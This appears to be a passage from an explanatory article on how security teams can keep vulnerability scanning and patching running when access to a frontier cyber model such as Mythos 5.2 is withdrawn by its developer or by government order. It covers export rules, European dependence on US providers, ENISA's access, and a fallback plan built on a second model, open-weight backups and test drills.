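| Developer withdraws approval | Anthropic can do this at any time, at its sole discretion | General models with standard safeguards, unless the developer closes the account |
| Developer retires a model | GPT-5.5-Cyber leaves OpenAI's API on 1 February 2027 | A newer model, after testing |
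| New security requirement | Anthropic's ban on API keys in Defense Access workspaces from 15 December | The same model, once the team complies |
| Cloud platform lacks support | Most Amazon Bedrock customers can't join Anthropic's programme | The same model directly from Anthropic or on another cloud |
| Rule on location or nationality | US banks cut off staff in Hong Kong | The same model for staff elsewhere |

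Bank staff in Hong Kong lost access to Anthropic's models without a new order. Heise reports that JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff there after Goldman Sachs had done the same, and that Goldman's agreement with Anthropic prohibits use in Greater China. A bank that passes security work between offices around the clock could therefore lose its tools during one office's shift.

Nationality rules are harder to apply to software than to people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that an internal tool or autonomous agent can send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without that employee logging in to it. A company would have to check who can use each connected tool, as well as who has an account with the developer.

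Data retention rules can change too. Anthropic lets approved customers with zero data retention keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 only until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available. After that, they will apparently have to adopt the new system or accept ordinary retention, so they should find out how much work the switch involves.

Customers of a managed service rely on the security firm's approval to use a model rather than their own, so they can lose access if the firm does. Before signing, they can ask which other models the firm has tested and what it commits to in the contract if the main model becomes unavailable.

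### How an in-house build fails

Nobody can switch off a downloaded model remotely. US export rules also exempt widely available software, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, and that exemption would presumably cover weights that anyone can download. A regulator or client could still forbid a team to use a particular model.

The more likely problem is that a downloaded model falls behind, because its abilities stay as they were at release while attackers can move to better models. Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which was already out in September. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known flaws, the score rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, so the newer model missed about half as many.

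A team that runs an open-weight model in-house can replace it with a better one only if somebody publishes the better model's weights. Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 shows that the next version of an open model may stay closed. The team can train its current model further, but it is unlikely to match a new frontier model that way.

Hardware can also fail, and a team that rents its servers may lose them when the contract ends. If the weights and harness exist only on those machines, the team loses the whole system.

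Staff are harder to replace. If the engineer who built the harness leaves and a software update later breaks it, the remaining staff may not know how to repair it. To prevent this, a second person can use the written instructions to rebuild the system on a clean machine once a year. This reveals gaps in the instructions while the engineer is still there to fill them.

### Dependence on US providers

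European politicians quickly criticised the suspension. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* quotes the French politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the suspension showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty.

The IAPP article also argues that nationality is a poor security filter. The order shut out a French defender protecting a power grid but didn't address a cybercriminal with US citizenship. The government could argue that foreign access makes it easier for a hostile intelligence service to obtain a model, but the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

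#### What ENISA obtained

Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, according to Bloomberg, as reported by Techzine. The Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive use only. ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1, and the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly didn't either.

The EU had some legal leverage. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in the spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to share Mythos, Regnier said the Commission would secure access if necessary once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. ENISA got Mythos 5 a month after those powers took effect, but the Commission credited "constructive collaboration" and Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether the powers made a difference.

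ENISA is also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A second supplier protects ENISA if one company withdraws access, but a US order could cover both. In June, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government. OpenAI said such reviews shouldn't become the long-term default. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models.

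ENISA's access doesn't by itself give European hospitals or power companies any access. The Commission is working with ENISA on a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

#### Alternatives to US models

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that full technological independence is neither achievable nor practical for Europe. It expects European governments to move national security data to home-grown systems while businesses continue to use US technology. It also proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls before they interrupt access.

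Defenders who need an alternative now can use Chinese open-weight models, which US export controls on American companies don't cover. A European company can keep using the copy it already has regardless of what the US government decides, but it would depend on a Chinese company choosing to publish the next model.

### Building a fallback

Suppose a company's security team runs its own harness on Mythos 5.2 and wants to keep checking flaws and patches the morning after it loses access to the model.

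The team first lists every tool that uses the model. Greenberg Traurig recommends checking aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because a tool may reach a model under another name or through another supplier. Some tools switch to a weaker model automatically, so the harness should record which model did each job. Otherwise, the team might mistake a drop in findings for an improvement in its code.

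The team then sends all model requests through one proxy, as the OSS-CRS framework does, and connects a second developer's model. It applies to that developer's vetted-access programme in advance because approval can take weeks. In June, a team approved by both developers could have moved to GPT-5.5 the same evening.

The team also needs an open-weight model in case an order covers both developers. Storing the weights is cheap, but running the model takes expensive servers. For routine scanning, the team can rent servers for a few days each quarter to test this backup, and agree in advance where it would get servers in an emergency. For incident response, it needs a backup that is already running, even if it has to be a smaller model.

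Next, the team saves test cases from flaws it has already fixed. Each case contains the vulnerable code, the repaired code, a working proof and the patch tests. The team stores these cases as securely as its other proofs and runs both models on them through the full harness. The results below are invented.

| Task | Cases | Mythos 5.2 succeeds | Spare succeeds | Plan if Mythos is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
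| Find the flaw | 20 | 17 | 11 | Read each file twice |
| Recognise repaired code as safe | 20 | 18 | 12 | Require a working proof before reporting a flaw |
| Trigger the flaw | 20 | 15 | 9 | Use the spare, and pass failures on serious flaws to a person |
| Write a patch that passes the tests | 20 | 16 | 13 | Use the spare, with the usual review |
| Build a full exploit | 10 | 6 | 0 | Postpone, or give the work to a specialist |

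If each reading had an independent 55% chance of finding a flaw, two readings would find about 80% of flaws, close to Mythos's 85%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model tends to miss the same difficult flaws each time. Two readings also produce more false alarms, and the spare model already flags 8 of the 20 repaired versions as vulnerable.

The team should list full exploits among the tasks the spare model can't do. Ten failures don't prove it never could, but the team shouldn't plan around a success it has never seen. If the team intends to hire a security firm for this work, it should check that the firm doesn't depend on the same main model.

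The team also needs to know whether it is allowed to switch models. A client's contract may limit which companies can process its code, and Greenberg Traurig advises checking such commitments before rerouting work. The firm also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the original.

Finally, the team switches Mythos off for a day and works with the spare model. This drill can reveal an expired password or a tool that nobody listed. The team should plan for a long outage, since even approved US organisations lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. When the main model returns, the team should use it to rescan whatever the spare checked, starting with code exposed to the internet.
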